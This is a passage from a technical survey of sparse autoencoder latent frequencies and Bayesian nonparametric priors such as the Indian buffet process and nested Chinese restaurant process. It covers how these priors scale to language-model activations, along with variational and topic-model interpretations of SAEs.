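*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) measured latent frequencies in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, an earlier public suite for Gemma 2. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell as $\text{rank}^{-0.74}$ in an SAE with 16,000 latents and as $\text{rank}^{-0.57}$ in one with 32,000. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) found an exponent of about $-1$ for SAEs on GPT-2, a small older language model.

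The table compares these slopes with two priors set to give roughly 65,000 features from 500 million tokens at 40 features per token. The first is the two-parameter IBP, which has $a=0$ but lets $\theta$ vary.

| | Fall in frequency from rank 100 to rank 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 30-fold |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | 14-fold |
| GPT-2, fitted curve | 94-fold |
| Two-parameter IBP, $\theta=107$ | 44-fold |
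| Three-parameter IBP, $a=0.3$, $\theta=1$ | 300,000-fold |

The SAEs differ in size and sparsity, so only large differences are meaningful. Still, the power-law prior with $\theta=1$ is clearly wrong. It has the right number of features but makes most of them far too rare. The 10,000th occurs about once in three million tokens. The two-parameter version comes much closer, even though its number of features grows only logarithmically. For moderately common features, choosing a suitable $\theta$ matters more than having a power law.

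No infinite version of these priors can follow the measured slopes at every rank. If frequencies fell as rank to the power $-1$ or more slowly, their sum, which is the average number of features per token, would be infinite. The three-parameter IBP requires a discount below 1 for the same reason, so its tail is steeper than $-1$. If an SAE's dictionary keeps growing while L0 stays fixed, the frequencies of its latents must also eventually fall faster than rank to the power $-1$.

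The GPT-2 data show some sign of this. Ayonrinde's curve fits very well between ranks 100 and 20,000, but rarer latents fire less often than it predicts. He attributes the shortfall to training, since latents that rarely fire receive few updates and become even less useful. A two-parameter IBP would also produce a shortfall, because its frequencies fall faster and faster with rank. We can't determine from the frequencies alone which explanation is correct.

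The most common latents don't fit well either. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee et al., 2026) trained SAEs on models that search for relevant documents. A group of latents appeared in nearly all documents, and the rest of the frequency curve was flatter than for ordinary words. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02–0.04% of an SAE's latents fire more than 90% of the time, but in one SAE 10% did. The two-parameter IBP in the table would have almost no features this common. A tree prior could put them at the root, where every token uses them.

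Latent frequencies are also an imperfect guide to feature frequencies. Michaud and colleagues point out that they are distorted by absorption and by latents that divide up a single multidimensional feature. They trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that dozens of latents could cover the circle. In a simulation with one common feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. When the strength of the feature varied as well as its position, which is probably more realistic, the SAEs stopped adding latents early. An SAE with 65,536 latents may therefore represent fewer than 65,536 features, but we don't know how many fewer.

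It isn't even clear that the number of features should grow without limit. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (2022) argues that the usual IBPs can produce many unnecessary features when the true number is finite, and proposes a version in which the number levels off. Choosing between logarithmic, power-law and bounded growth is a modelling decision, much like choosing the shape of a prefix distribution.

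### Learning L0

The practical argument for learning a setting may be strongest for L0. Most SAE designs require the user to set it, directly or through a penalty weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE trained with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. They generated activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. Only the one with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent mixed several features.

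This mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true features had an error of 4.88. The mixing is a form of feature hedging, caused by too few active latents instead of too small a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss.

To find a good L0 for a real model, they measured how much the decoder directions overlap, since mixed latents tend to point in similar directions. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and classifiers that used a few latents also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap often changes little over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it is more useful for detecting an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one. At an L0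 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so a single threshold for all latents may not be right.

Under an IBP, a token gets another feature whenever the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty, so the average number of features per token (L0) results from fitting the model instead of being fixed in advance. For a feature present on 1% of tokens, the penalty for switching it on is $\log 99\approx4.6$ nats. If we ignore the prior on strengths and the overlap with other features, a feature of strength $w$ improves the fit by $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The feature is therefore worth including if $w$ is more than about $3\sigma$.

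The noise level $\sigma$ thus strongly influences L0. Halving $\sigma$ halves the strength a feature needs to be included, so the model uses more weak features. We can also learn $\sigma$ from the marginal likelihood, but the result is reliable only if the actual noise resembles the Gaussian noise in the model. If the leftover part of an activation consists of many weak features, the model may treat them as noise and infer an L0 that is too low.

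## How large a problem can these models handle?

Learning a prior's settings from the data is useful only if we can fit the model to enough data. Researchers have fitted models with tree priors to as much text as a typical SAE is trained on. But the trees had far fewer nodes than an SAE has latents, and the data were word counts instead of activations.

Paisley and colleagues fitted the nHDP on a single desktop computer. *Large-scale Distributed Dependent Nonparametric Trees* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2015) used 64 processor cores to fit a tree-structured stick-breaking prior, extended so that topics can change over time. *Scalable Training of Hierarchical Topic Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) fitted hLDA on 50 machines. The single-thread times in the table come from a preprint of the same work, *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models* (Chen, Zhu and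 colleagues, 2017).

| Model | Data | Nodes | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA, older public software | 3,000 news articles, 0.7 million words | about 300 | one thread | 70 minutes for 70 sweeps |
| hLDA, new sampler | the same articles | about 300 | one thread | 38 seconds for 70 sweeps |
| nHDP | 1.8 million news articles, 457 million words | 1,220 at the start | one desktop | about 20 hours for one pass |
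| Tree-structured stick-breaking | 8 million documents | 10,000 | 64 cores | 36 hours |
| hLDA, new sampler | 131 million web pages, 28 billion words | 1,722 | 50 machines, 1,200 cores | 7 hours |

The new hLDA sampler is 111 times faster than the older software according to the preprint's times, and 87 times faster according to the published paper. Chen and colleagues' system handled the largest document collection. Hu and colleagues' system built the largest tree, with about six times as many nodes, from far fewer documents.

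### Gibbs sampling on many processors

The collapsed Gibbs sampler for hLDA averages over the topics exactly, so the probability of a word depends on the current topic assignments of the words in all the other documents. Each reassignment changes the counts used to sample the next document. If several processors work on different documents at once, they use outdated counts.

Processors can work independently during each sweep through the data if the sampler draws the topics explicitly and keeps them fixed until the sweep ends. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the model predicted held-out words less well.

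They blame new and small topics, whose counts can change completely within one sweep. Suppose one processor creates a new topic for chess and another creates one for gardening. Both may place their topic at the same empty node, and the sampler then learns a single topic that mixes the two. For flat models, an algorithm can sometimes match up the new topics from different processors, but it isn't clear how to do this on a tree.

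The solution is to collapse only the small topics. Topics with many documents change slowly, so the sampler can hold them fixed during a sweep with little harm. In one run with about 500 topics, 427 had at least 64 documents, and together they covered 99.7% of the documents. This partially collapsed sampler predicted about as well as the fully collapsed one and ran 2.3 times faster on a single thread. The rest of the speed-up over the older software came from more efficient code.

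It also runs well in parallel. Going from 10 processors to 100 made it about seven times faster, though its predictions were slightly worse above 80 processors. Flat models have similar samplers. *Sparse Parallel Training of Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Topic Models* (2019) uses partial collapsing for a flat list of topics, and *Distributed Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Ge et al., 2015) ran a sampler without truncation on up to 512 cores.

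Collapsing takes more computation for the Indian buffet process (IBP). In the linear-Gaussian model with $K$ features, averaging over the directions requires the inverse of a $K\times K$ matrix that records which features occur together. Removing a token from the data generally changes every entry of that inverse, which has 4.3 billion entries when $K$ is 65,536. A direct update therefore takes about 28 times as much work as running an SAE encoder with as many latents on one token from Gemma-2-2B. The encoder needs about 151 million multiplications, since the model's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Sampling the directions explicitly avoids these updates, but the sampler then explores more slowly because it must alternate between changing the directions and changing the switches.

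Published tests of IBP methods are also small. Tung and colleagues tested their spectral method on only 100 to 500 artificial images, and found it faster than a variational method, with comparable accuracy. The experiments with beta diffusion trees used at most 400 data points.

### Variational inference and minibatches

Variational inference gives each unknown a simple distribution and adjusts these distributions to raise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. A computer can store only finitely many distributions, so the usual approach is to truncate the tree. The fit can then leave nodes unused but can't add more. On Wikipedia, the fitted nHDP used only a small subset of its 1,220 nodes, so the cap on the total was probably high enough, although the limit on children per node could still have been too low for some nodes.

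In its basic form, variational inference goes through the whole collection before it updates the tree once. Paisley and colleagues used stochastic variational inference, which updates the tree after every minibatch, a small random sample of documents. The algorithm first works out which nodes each document in the sample uses. It then scales up the sample's word counts to the size of the collection and averages them with the old counts. If $n$ is the count of one word at one node, the update is, apart from a small constant from the prior,

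$$n \;\leftarrow\; (1-\rho)\,n + \rho\,\frac{D}{B}\,n_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of documents in the collection, $B$ is the number in the minibatch, and $\rho$ is the step size. Suppose a minibatch of 1,000 articles from a collection of 1.8 million uses a word 12 times at a node. Scaling this by $D/B$ gives an estimate of 21,600 for the whole collection. If the old count is 10,000 and $\rho=0.1$, the new count is 11,160. The step size has to shrink during training so that the counts settle, but slowly enough that later documents still affect them.

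The topics settled after one pass over the *New York Times* articles. That pass took 20 hours, or about 6,300 words per second. SAE training uses minibatches similarly, so this method would be the easiest to fit into an existing SAE pipeline.

Hu and colleagues used a version without a step size. It stores a summary of each batch and replaces that summary each time it processes the batch again. If a batch last contributed 12 to a count and now contributes 15, the total rises by 3.

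Their algorithm also avoids a fixed truncation by adding and removing nodes during fitting:

- A birth picks a node, with larger nodes more likely, and gives it a new child. The child's direction starts out close to the parent's but different from its siblings'. The algorithm always accepts a birth.
- A merge combines two similar siblings, or a child with its parent. The algorithm accepts a merge only if it improves the lower bound.

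Each birth or merge affects only a small part of the tree, so different processors can change different parts at the same time. The system processes documents while the tree is fixed, then changes the tree, and repeats.

This model represents each document as a unit vector, so its input is closer to activations than hLDA's is. But like other tree-structured stick-breaking models, it assigns each document to only one node.

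A simpler way to build a large tree is to fit a flat topic model, divide the data by topic, and repeat within each part. *Large-Scale Hierarchical Topic Models* (Pujara and Skomoroch, 2012) takes this approach and processes the subtrees in parallel. Because the tree is built from the top down, a bad division near the root is hard to correct using evidence from lower levels.

### Letting the noise shrink to zero

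A small-variance limit turns a Bayesian model into an ordinary loss by letting the noise go to zero. Take a Dirichlet process mixture of round Gaussian clusters, each with variance $\sigma^2$. For a data point $x$, the penalty for joining cluster $k$, which has centre $\mu_k$ and $m_k$ members, is

$$\frac{\|x-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log m_k$$

up to terms that are the same for every existing cluster. Opening a new cluster adds a penalty of $-\log\alpha$. Now set $\alpha=e^{-\lambda/(2\sigma^2)}$, multiply all the penalties by $2\sigma^2$, and let $\sigma$ go to zero. The penalty for joining cluster $k$ becomes $\|x-\mu_k\|^2$, and the penalty for a new cluster becomes $\lambda$. The whole loss is

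$$\sum_i \|x_i-\mu_{k(i)}\|^2+\lambda K$$

where $k(i)$ is the cluster of point $i$ and $K$ is the number of clusters. This is the loss of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, plus a fixed price for each cluster. With $\lambda=4$, a point at distance 1.5 from the nearest centre joins that cluster, because $1.5^2=2.25$. A point at distance 2.5 opens a new one, because $2.5^2=6.25$.

We can do the same for the nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP). The first visitor to a restaurant always opens a new table, so a node's first child has no penalty and each further child adds $\lambda$. Summed over all nodes, the penalty is $\lambda(L-1)$, where $L$ is the number of leaves. In this limit, a new branch at the top of a three-level tree therefore adds the same penalty as a new leaf under an existing branch, even though it adds two nodes instead of one.

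The loss that Liang and colleagues derived from the IBP is a limit of this kind, with one penalty for each nonzero weight and another for each feature. They avoided sampling because it would have required running a neural network many times. They adjusted the IBP's settings along with the noise; otherwise, the best solution would have given every data point its own feature. Replacing the count of nonzero weights with an L1 penalty makes most of the loss trainable by gradient descent.

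The loss in this limit is close to an SAE loss except for the penalty per feature, so it should scale about as well. But the limit discards information about how common each feature is. Under an IBP, the penalty for switching on a feature is 2.2 nats if it occurs on 10% of tokens and 6.9 nats if it occurs on 0.1%, whereas in the limit the penalty is the same for both.

The small-variance limit also favors absorption. A "Lily" token adds two units to the loss if "female name" and "Lily" are both active, but only one if a single latent represents both. To remove this incentive, the loss would need a separate discount for children, like the one a tree prior provides.

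### The arithmetic compared with an SAE

The *New York Times* articles contain about $1.8\text{ million}\times254\approx457$ million words, close to the 500 million tokens that Bussmann and colleagues used for their largest Matryoshka SAEs. But those SAEs had 65,536 latents, about 54 times as many as the nHDP had nodes and more than six times as many as the tree of 10,000 nodes had.

Many SAEs are larger than any tree in the table. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several public suites with up to 256,000 latents per SAE. By 2024, OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic had trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 3,400 times the number of nodes in the largest tree in the table.

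The type of data also affects how much computation is needed. To score a word at a node, hLDA looks up one number, the word's log probability there. Scoring an activation from Gemma-2-2B at a node takes 2,304 multiplications. The hLDA run on 28 billion words needed about 48 trillion additions per sweep to score all 1,722 nodes. Scoring 500 million activations at 65,536 nodes would take about 75,000 trillion multiplications and as many additions. Each of those counts is roughly 1,600 times the number of additions per sweep in the hLDA run.

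This computation is practical on modern hardware because it is the same matrix multiplication that an SAE encoder performs. A graphics processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 25 minutes. He and colleagues had 14 such processors and trained SAEs on 5 to 9 billion tokens. Shafran and colleagues fitted flat mixtures to activations, which also shows that mixture models can handle the number of dimensions in activations and a large number of components.

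The computation becomes too slow when the algorithm has to repeat this step many times. A sampler that makes 70 sweeps would need about 29 hours on the same processor. Using several branches per token is also slow. If an algorithm selects 40 nodes one at a time and scores every node again after each choice, a single pass takes about 17 hours. It could avoid much of this work by scoring only the children of nodes it has already selected, as the nHDP does. An SAE avoids the repetition because its encoder estimates all the latents in one step.

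### The search for a good tree

More processors make each sweep faster, but they don't help a sampler leave a bad tree. A sampler that moves one data point at a time can fail to reach the correct tree even when that tree is far more probable.

Suppose a node wrongly combines two large groups of 2,304-dimensional activations. The two correct centres are independent draws from a Gaussian prior, and the noise around each has the same variance as the prior. The combined node's centre is halfway between the two correct centres. The table compares the average penalty for leaving some activations from one group in the combined node with the penalty for moving them to an empty node. Both penalties are in nats, relative to putting the activations in a node that already has the correct centre.

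| Activations moved together | Stay in the combined node | Move to an empty node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 798 |
| 2 | 1,152 | 1,266 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1,597 |

Moving three activations together improves the fit by 131 nats, which exceeds the tree prior's penalty for the new node. Moving only one makes the fit 222 nats worse, because a single activation gives too little information about where the new centre should be. A collapsed Gibbs sampler that moves one activation at a time would almost never take that first step, so in practice it would not separate the groups.

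Chen and colleagues observed something similar in text. The probabilities of a document's words differ so much between paths that the choice of path is almost deterministic, and the sampler rarely leaves a path by chance. In a tree, separating two topics that share a node is harder still if the node already has a subtree, because some of its descendants must move to a new sibling. Moves that split or merge whole nodes can do this, but the computation they need typically grows with the square of the number of topics. With 65,536 nodes, there are about 2.1 billion pairs. Hu and colleagues reduce this number by merging only siblings or a parent and child, and by favouring pairs that point in similar directions.

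hLDA can also get stuck because it updates paths and levels separately. Once a document has a path, the sampler assigns its words to the levels that suit that path. A better path may then look worse because the words are on the wrong levels for it. Chen and colleagues avoid this during the first 32 sweeps by averaging over random level assignments when they choose a path. The model then predicted held-out words better, and five random assignments per document were enough.

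The starting tree matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues start with no documents and add them in small batches, so the tree grows gradually. Paisley and colleagues start the nHDP from hierarchical k-means on a sample of about 10,000 documents. Each starting topic is half a cluster's average and half a nearly uniform distribution, so fitting can still change it. But the clustering determines which topics start under the same parent, and their algorithm cannot move a subtree from one parent to another.

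## What happens when Bayesian priors are built into autoencoders?

A sampler needs many passes to infer which features each token has, while an SAE's encoder estimates them all in one step. Bayesian autoencoders combine an encoder with an explicit prior. Researchers have tried priors ranging from a single normal distribution to a nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP). Girrbach and Akata argue that the ordinary SAE already has the prior of a topic model.

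### The SAE as a topic model

Their continuous topic model adapts latent Dirichlet allocation to vectors. Each topic $k$ has a direction $d_k$ instead of a distribution over words. The model generates a vector $x$ in four steps:

1. Draw proportions $\theta\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$ over $K$ topics.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic from $\theta$, a direction from a Gaussian centred on that topic's direction, and a strength from $\mathrm{Gamma}(a_0,\beta)$, a distribution over positive numbers with mean $a_0/\beta$.
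4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

The derivation of the SAE loss rests on three assumptions:

- The contributions are very many and very small. As $\rho$ grows and $a_0$ shrinks, their product approaches a constant $\kappa$.
- All contributions to a topic point exactly along that topic's direction.
- Given $\theta$, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

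Only the total strength $z_k$ of each topic then matters, and in the limit it has the distribution $\mathrm{Gamma}(\kappa\theta_k,\beta)$. The overall strength $s=\sum_k z_k$ has the distribution $\mathrm{Gamma}(\kappa,\beta)$, and the shares $z_k/s$ have the distribution $\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\kappa\theta)$. For large $\kappa$ the shares are close to $\theta$, so Girrbach and Akata replace $z_k$ by $s\theta_k$. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

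$$\frac{\|x-\sum_k s\theta_k d_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\beta s+(1-\kappa)\log s+\sum_k(1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

Setting $\kappa=1$ and every $\alpha_k=1$ removes both logarithmic terms. This leaves the squared error and $\beta s$, which is the L1 penalty because $s$ is the sum of the latents.

However, the derivation needs a large $\kappa$ for one step and $\kappa=1$ for the next. For two topics with equal proportions, the standard deviation of a topic's share is 0.05 at $\kappa=100$ but 0.35 at $\kappa=1$, where one topic has more than 90% of the strength in about 41% of draws. Replacing the shares by $\theta$ is therefore a poor approximation at $\kappa=1$, the value that gives the L1 penalty.

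The result also depends on which variables we use when we look for the peak of the posterior. The formula above gives the density of $s$ and $\theta$, but an SAE outputs the latents $z_k$. Changing variables divides the density by $s^{K-1}$, so with every $\alpha_k=1$ the penalty on the latents is

$$\beta s+(K-\kappa)\log s$$

The SAEs in the paper's experiments had 3,072 latents. With $\kappa=1$, halving every latent's value lowers the logarithmic term by about 2,100 nats. The term falls without limit as $s$ approaches zero, so the posterior for every input peaks where all latents are off.

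The extra term vanishes when $\kappa=K$. The latents then have independent exponential priors with rate $\beta$, and minimizing the L1 loss gives exactly their MAP estimate. But the average total strength is $K/\beta$ instead of $1/\beta$, and the shares still vary widely around $\theta$. For a topic with proportion $1/K$, the standard deviation of the share is also about $1/K$. The L1 penalty therefore has a sound Bayesian interpretation, but its link to a topic model is weaker than the derivation suggests.

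For SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, Girrbach and Akata drop the assumption of many small contributions. A topic that receives $r$ contributions on average is then absent with probability $e^{-r}$. With $r=0.01$, it is absent from 99% of inputs, much as a feature with a spike-and-slab prior would be. Finding the best set of active topics would require searching all subsets, so they treat the encoder's choice of the largest latents as an approximation.

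The independence assumption is a problem for hierarchies because it encourages absorption. Girrbach and Akata note that Matryoshka SAEs relax it, and they leave a hierarchical topic model to future work. *Priors in Time* (2025) identifies another independence assumption in the SAE loss. Penalizing each token separately assumes that latents are independent over time and that every token needs about the same number of them. If concepts accumulate over a long text, later activations may need more latents than the sparsity setting allows. Exchangeable priors such as the Chinese restaurant process (CRP) also ignore token order.

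### Do the latents make good topics?

Girrbach and Akata trained SAEs on vectors that represent whole documents or images, then learned a word distribution for each latent. A fixed background distribution supplied 30% of the words, so the latents did not have to account for common words. This background works like the root topic in hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA), except that its share is set by hand. They then grouped the latents into between 50 and 500 topics with k-means.

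To test the topics, they gave a language model six words, five from one topic and one from another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The table compares the SAE with the best of eight neural topic models in each setting.

| | Text, 50 topics | Text, 500 topics | Images, 50 topics | Images, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE topics | 54% | 40% | 43% | 37% |
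| Best other model | 45% | 32% | 42% | 31% |

The SAE topics were also the second most diverse on text at every number of topics. These results support SAEs as a practical tool for topic modelling. They provide little evidence about the derivation, since the word distributions and the grouping come from separate steps after training. None of the eight models learns a tree, so the comparison doesn't show how SAE topics would compare with hLDA's.

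### An encoder instead of per-token inference

The variational methods for the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process fit a separate distribution to each document. Doing the same for 500 million tokens would require solving 500 million small optimisation problems. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead trains an encoder that takes $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent. The encoder uses the same weights for every input, so a new token needs only one pass through it. But the resulting distribution may be less accurate for a particular token than one fitted to that token alone.

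If the prior on each latent is a standard normal distribution and the decoder's noise has variance $\gamma$, the loss for one input is, up to a term that depends only on $\gamma$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}(z)\|^2}{2\gamma}+\frac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right), \qquad z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$$

where each $\varepsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Writing the sample as $\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$ lets gradients reach the encoder.

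The KL divergence is zero when $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$. The latent is then pure noise and carries no information about the input. If this happens on every input, the decoder learns to ignore the latent, a failure often called posterior collapse.

### Variational SAEs on language-model activations

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sampling noise would improve an SAE. Noise limits how much information a latent can carry, and they expected this to favour general features over fine distinctions. They trained on activations from a one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents and a TopK rule that kept 256 of them per token. Each main comparison used 13 training runs per setting.

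| SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 90% |
| Variational, variance fixed at 1 and no sampling | 89% |
| Variational, with sampling and a KL weight of 0.0001 | 33% |
| Variational, with sampling and no KL term | 35% |
| Variational, with sampling at the lowest noise tested | 75% |

Public implementations fix the variance at 1 by default and skip the sampling. The KL term then reduces to $\frac12\|\mu\|^2$, so the model is a TopK SAE with a squared penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this algebraically, and also in training once they matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder.

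Some absorption still lowers a squared penalty. In the "Lily" example, suppose decoder columns have length one and the Lily latent's column points along $v+\delta u$. The Lily latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the female-name latent fires at $1-\delta$. The sum of their squares is $2-2\delta+2\delta^2$, which is smallest at $\delta=1/2$. The female-name latent would therefore fire on "Lily" at half its normal strength.

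When latents were sampled, most of the loss in reconstruction came from noise changing which latents were selected. On a trained TopK SAE, the gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was typically 0.0001, while the smallest noise the variational version allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. In one trained model, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 selected latents, compared with 32 expected by chance. The KL term accounted for 4% of the lost reconstruction.

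Baker and Li also tried JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number. Its selection of latents was much more stable, but noise disrupted the sparsity. At the highest noise level, an average of 122 latents were active instead of the target of 256. Even at the lowest noise level, the model explained only 78% of the variance, compared with 92% without noise.

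They concluded that the noise does not push the dictionary towards general features. The evidence comes from only one small model, with an eighth of its dictionary active on every token, far more than usual. But the selection problem should also occur in larger TopK SAEs whenever the noise exceeds the gap at the cutoff.

In a separate comparison on Pythia-70M, a variational SAE also left many latents unused, with only 1,474 of 8,192 live. The prior may not be the cause, because this SAE lacked the loss term that Baker and Li's ordinary SAE used to revive dead latents. Compared with an ordinary SAE cut down to the same number of latents, it did better on spurious correlation removal and worse on targeted probe perturbation.

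### A normal prior makes inactive latents expensive

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) explains why a standard VAE with a linear decoder is unsuitable for activations. A specific latent such as "Lily" should be off on most tokens. The KL term favours $\sigma_j=1$ for an inactive latent, but the decoder then adds that latent's noise to the reconstruction. The model can avoid this by setting the latent's decoder column to zero, which disables it for every token, or by keeping $\sigma_j$ small on every token, which increases the KL penalty. Either way, the model uses the same latents on every input.

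We can calculate which features survive. Suppose a feature with its own orthogonal direction is present on a fraction $f$ of tokens with strength $w$, and its latent has a decoder column of length $c$. An inactive latent then has a cost of $\frac12\log(1+c^2/\gamma)$ nats per token, even with the best choice of $\sigma_j$. Balancing this against the improvement on tokens that have the feature gives

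$$c^2=fw^2-\gamma$$

if the right-hand side is positive, and $c=0$ otherwise. A feature on 1% of tokens must therefore be more than ten times as strong as the noise's standard deviation, compared with about three times under an Indian buffet process (IBP). For a feature on 0.1% of tokens, the factor is about 32. A normal prior thus tends to discard the specific end of a hierarchy.

Lu and colleagues propose VAEase, a hybrid of the SAE and the VAE that multiplies each sampled latent by $1-\sigma_j$ before decoding. A latent with $\sigma_j=1$ contributes nothing to the decoder's input, while one with $\sigma_j$ near zero passes through almost unchanged. Inactive latents add nothing to the loss, and the set of active latents can differ between inputs. The model learns the noise variance $\gamma$ from the data and needs no penalty weight.

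One test used artificial data from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. The VAE used 13 latents on each subspace, about as many as the twelve dimensions of all three combined. The hybrid used 5, 4 and 4, and an SAE with an L1 penalty used 10, 11 and 8. Each model was also trained on 2.1 million activations from a Pythia language model.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average number of active latents |
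|---|---|---|
| SAE, L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE, TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| Hybrid | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The hybrid had the lowest error and the fewest active latents. But the models had only 300 latents for activations with 512 dimensions, while SAEs for interpretability usually have many times more latents than dimensions. Lu and colleagues also didn't examine what the latents represented.

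Fewer active latents can be a sign of absorption. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, each active latent has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, so representing "Lily" correctly with two latents takes about 4.6 nats. A single absorbing latent takes only about 2.7 nats, including the extra precision its longer decoder column requires. The hybrid fixes the problem of inactive latents but still rewards absorption.

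### Priors with exact zeros

Baker and Li suggest a spike-and-slab prior as another solution. For an autoencoder with an IBP prior, the encoder would output the probability $q_k$ that feature $k$ is present, as well as a distribution for its strength. If the prior probability is $\pi_k$, the KL divergence for the switch is

$$q_k\log\frac{q_k}{\pi_k}+(1-q_k)\log\frac{1-q_k}{1-\pi_k}$$

With $\pi_k=0.01$, a switch that is certainly off has a penalty of 0.01 nats, so rare features add little to the loss on tokens that lack them.

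An on-off choice is hard to train because gradients can't pass through it. Baker and Li point to two standard approximations, the Gumbel-Softmax and Concrete distributions, which replace the choice with a number between 0 and 1 during training. Using either one would put the noise into the choice instead of adding it to the latent beforehand. The stick-breaking version of the Indian Buffet Process also ranks features by frequency, so an encoder that starts with poor directions could leave many low-ranked latents unused.

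### A tree prior on activations from video frames

The closest published precedent for an nCRP on language-model activations seems to be the video model in Goyal, Hu and colleagues' *Nonparametric Variational Auto-encoders for Hierarchical Representation Learning* (2017). They took one frame every five seconds from 2,548 videos and ran each frame through VGG-16, an image-recognition network, to get a vector of 4,096 activations. An encoder reduced each vector to a code of 48 numbers, and a tree with an nCRP prior organised the codes.

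Each node's centre is drawn from a Gaussian around its parent's centre. Each video has its own probabilities over paths through the tree. Each frame follows one path to a leaf, and the leaf's Gaussian generates the frame's code. Videos and frames correspond to documents and words in a topic model. A language-model version could treat a text as the video and its tokens as the frames.

The encoder replaces only part of the inference. After each pass of network training, the algorithm holds the codes fixed and updates the tree and the probability that each frame takes each path, which still requires comparing each frame's code with every leaf. The next pass adjusts the encoder and decoder to fit the new tree.

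The tree's size depends on two thresholds as well as the prior. The algorithm splits a leaf when the codes assigned to it are too spread out, and removes a leaf when its share of the data is too small. The researchers chose both thresholds, and the number of new children per split, using separate validation videos. For language-model activations, a minimum share of 0.1% would remove every leaf for a feature that occurs on fewer than one token in a thousand.

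Goyal and colleagues labelled each leaf with its most common activity, then classified frames from new videos. The tree model classified 42.4% of them correctly, compared with 39.1% for a VAE with a flat Gaussian mixture and 34.9% for k-means. It beat both on 8 of the 15 activities. The new frames had a higher log likelihood under the tree model than under a VAE with a normal prior, but this measure covered only reconstruction from the codes. The labels had no hierarchy, so the researchers judged the tree by eye. One branch went from vehicles to repairs and then to bicycles and car wheels.

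The internal nodes are a weakness. No frame stops at them, so the update sets each one's centre to the plain average of its parent's and children's centres, which, as we saw earlier, mixes the children's directions into the parent's. The tree also acts on compressed codes, which makes it harder to read a node as a direction in the original activations.

### Letting internal nodes generate data

*Hierarchically Clustered Representation Learning* (Shin, Song and Moon, 2019) lets every node generate codes. As in hLDA, each data point has a path and its own distribution over levels. The model picks a level and draws the code from the Gaussian at the path's node on that level. A second encoder estimates the distribution over levels.

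They compared this model with Goyal and colleagues' nCRP model, using the public code for the nCRP model. The F-score in the table measures how well the learned tree matches known categories. The trees had three levels for the images and four for the text collections.

| | CIFAR-100 images | Reuters news | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative log likelihood (lower is better)** | | | |
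| VAE with a normal prior | 1,960 | 2,559 | 2,736 |
| nCRP model | 2,970 | 2,646 | 2,714 |
| Shin and colleagues' model | 1,843 | 2,535 | 2,703 |
| **F-score (higher is better)** | | | |
| Hierarchical k-means | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| nCRP model | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Shin and colleagues' model | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The nCRP model fitted the images and the news much worse than a VAE with no tree, yet it recovered the categories fairly well. Predictive fit is therefore an unreliable measure of a tree's quality.

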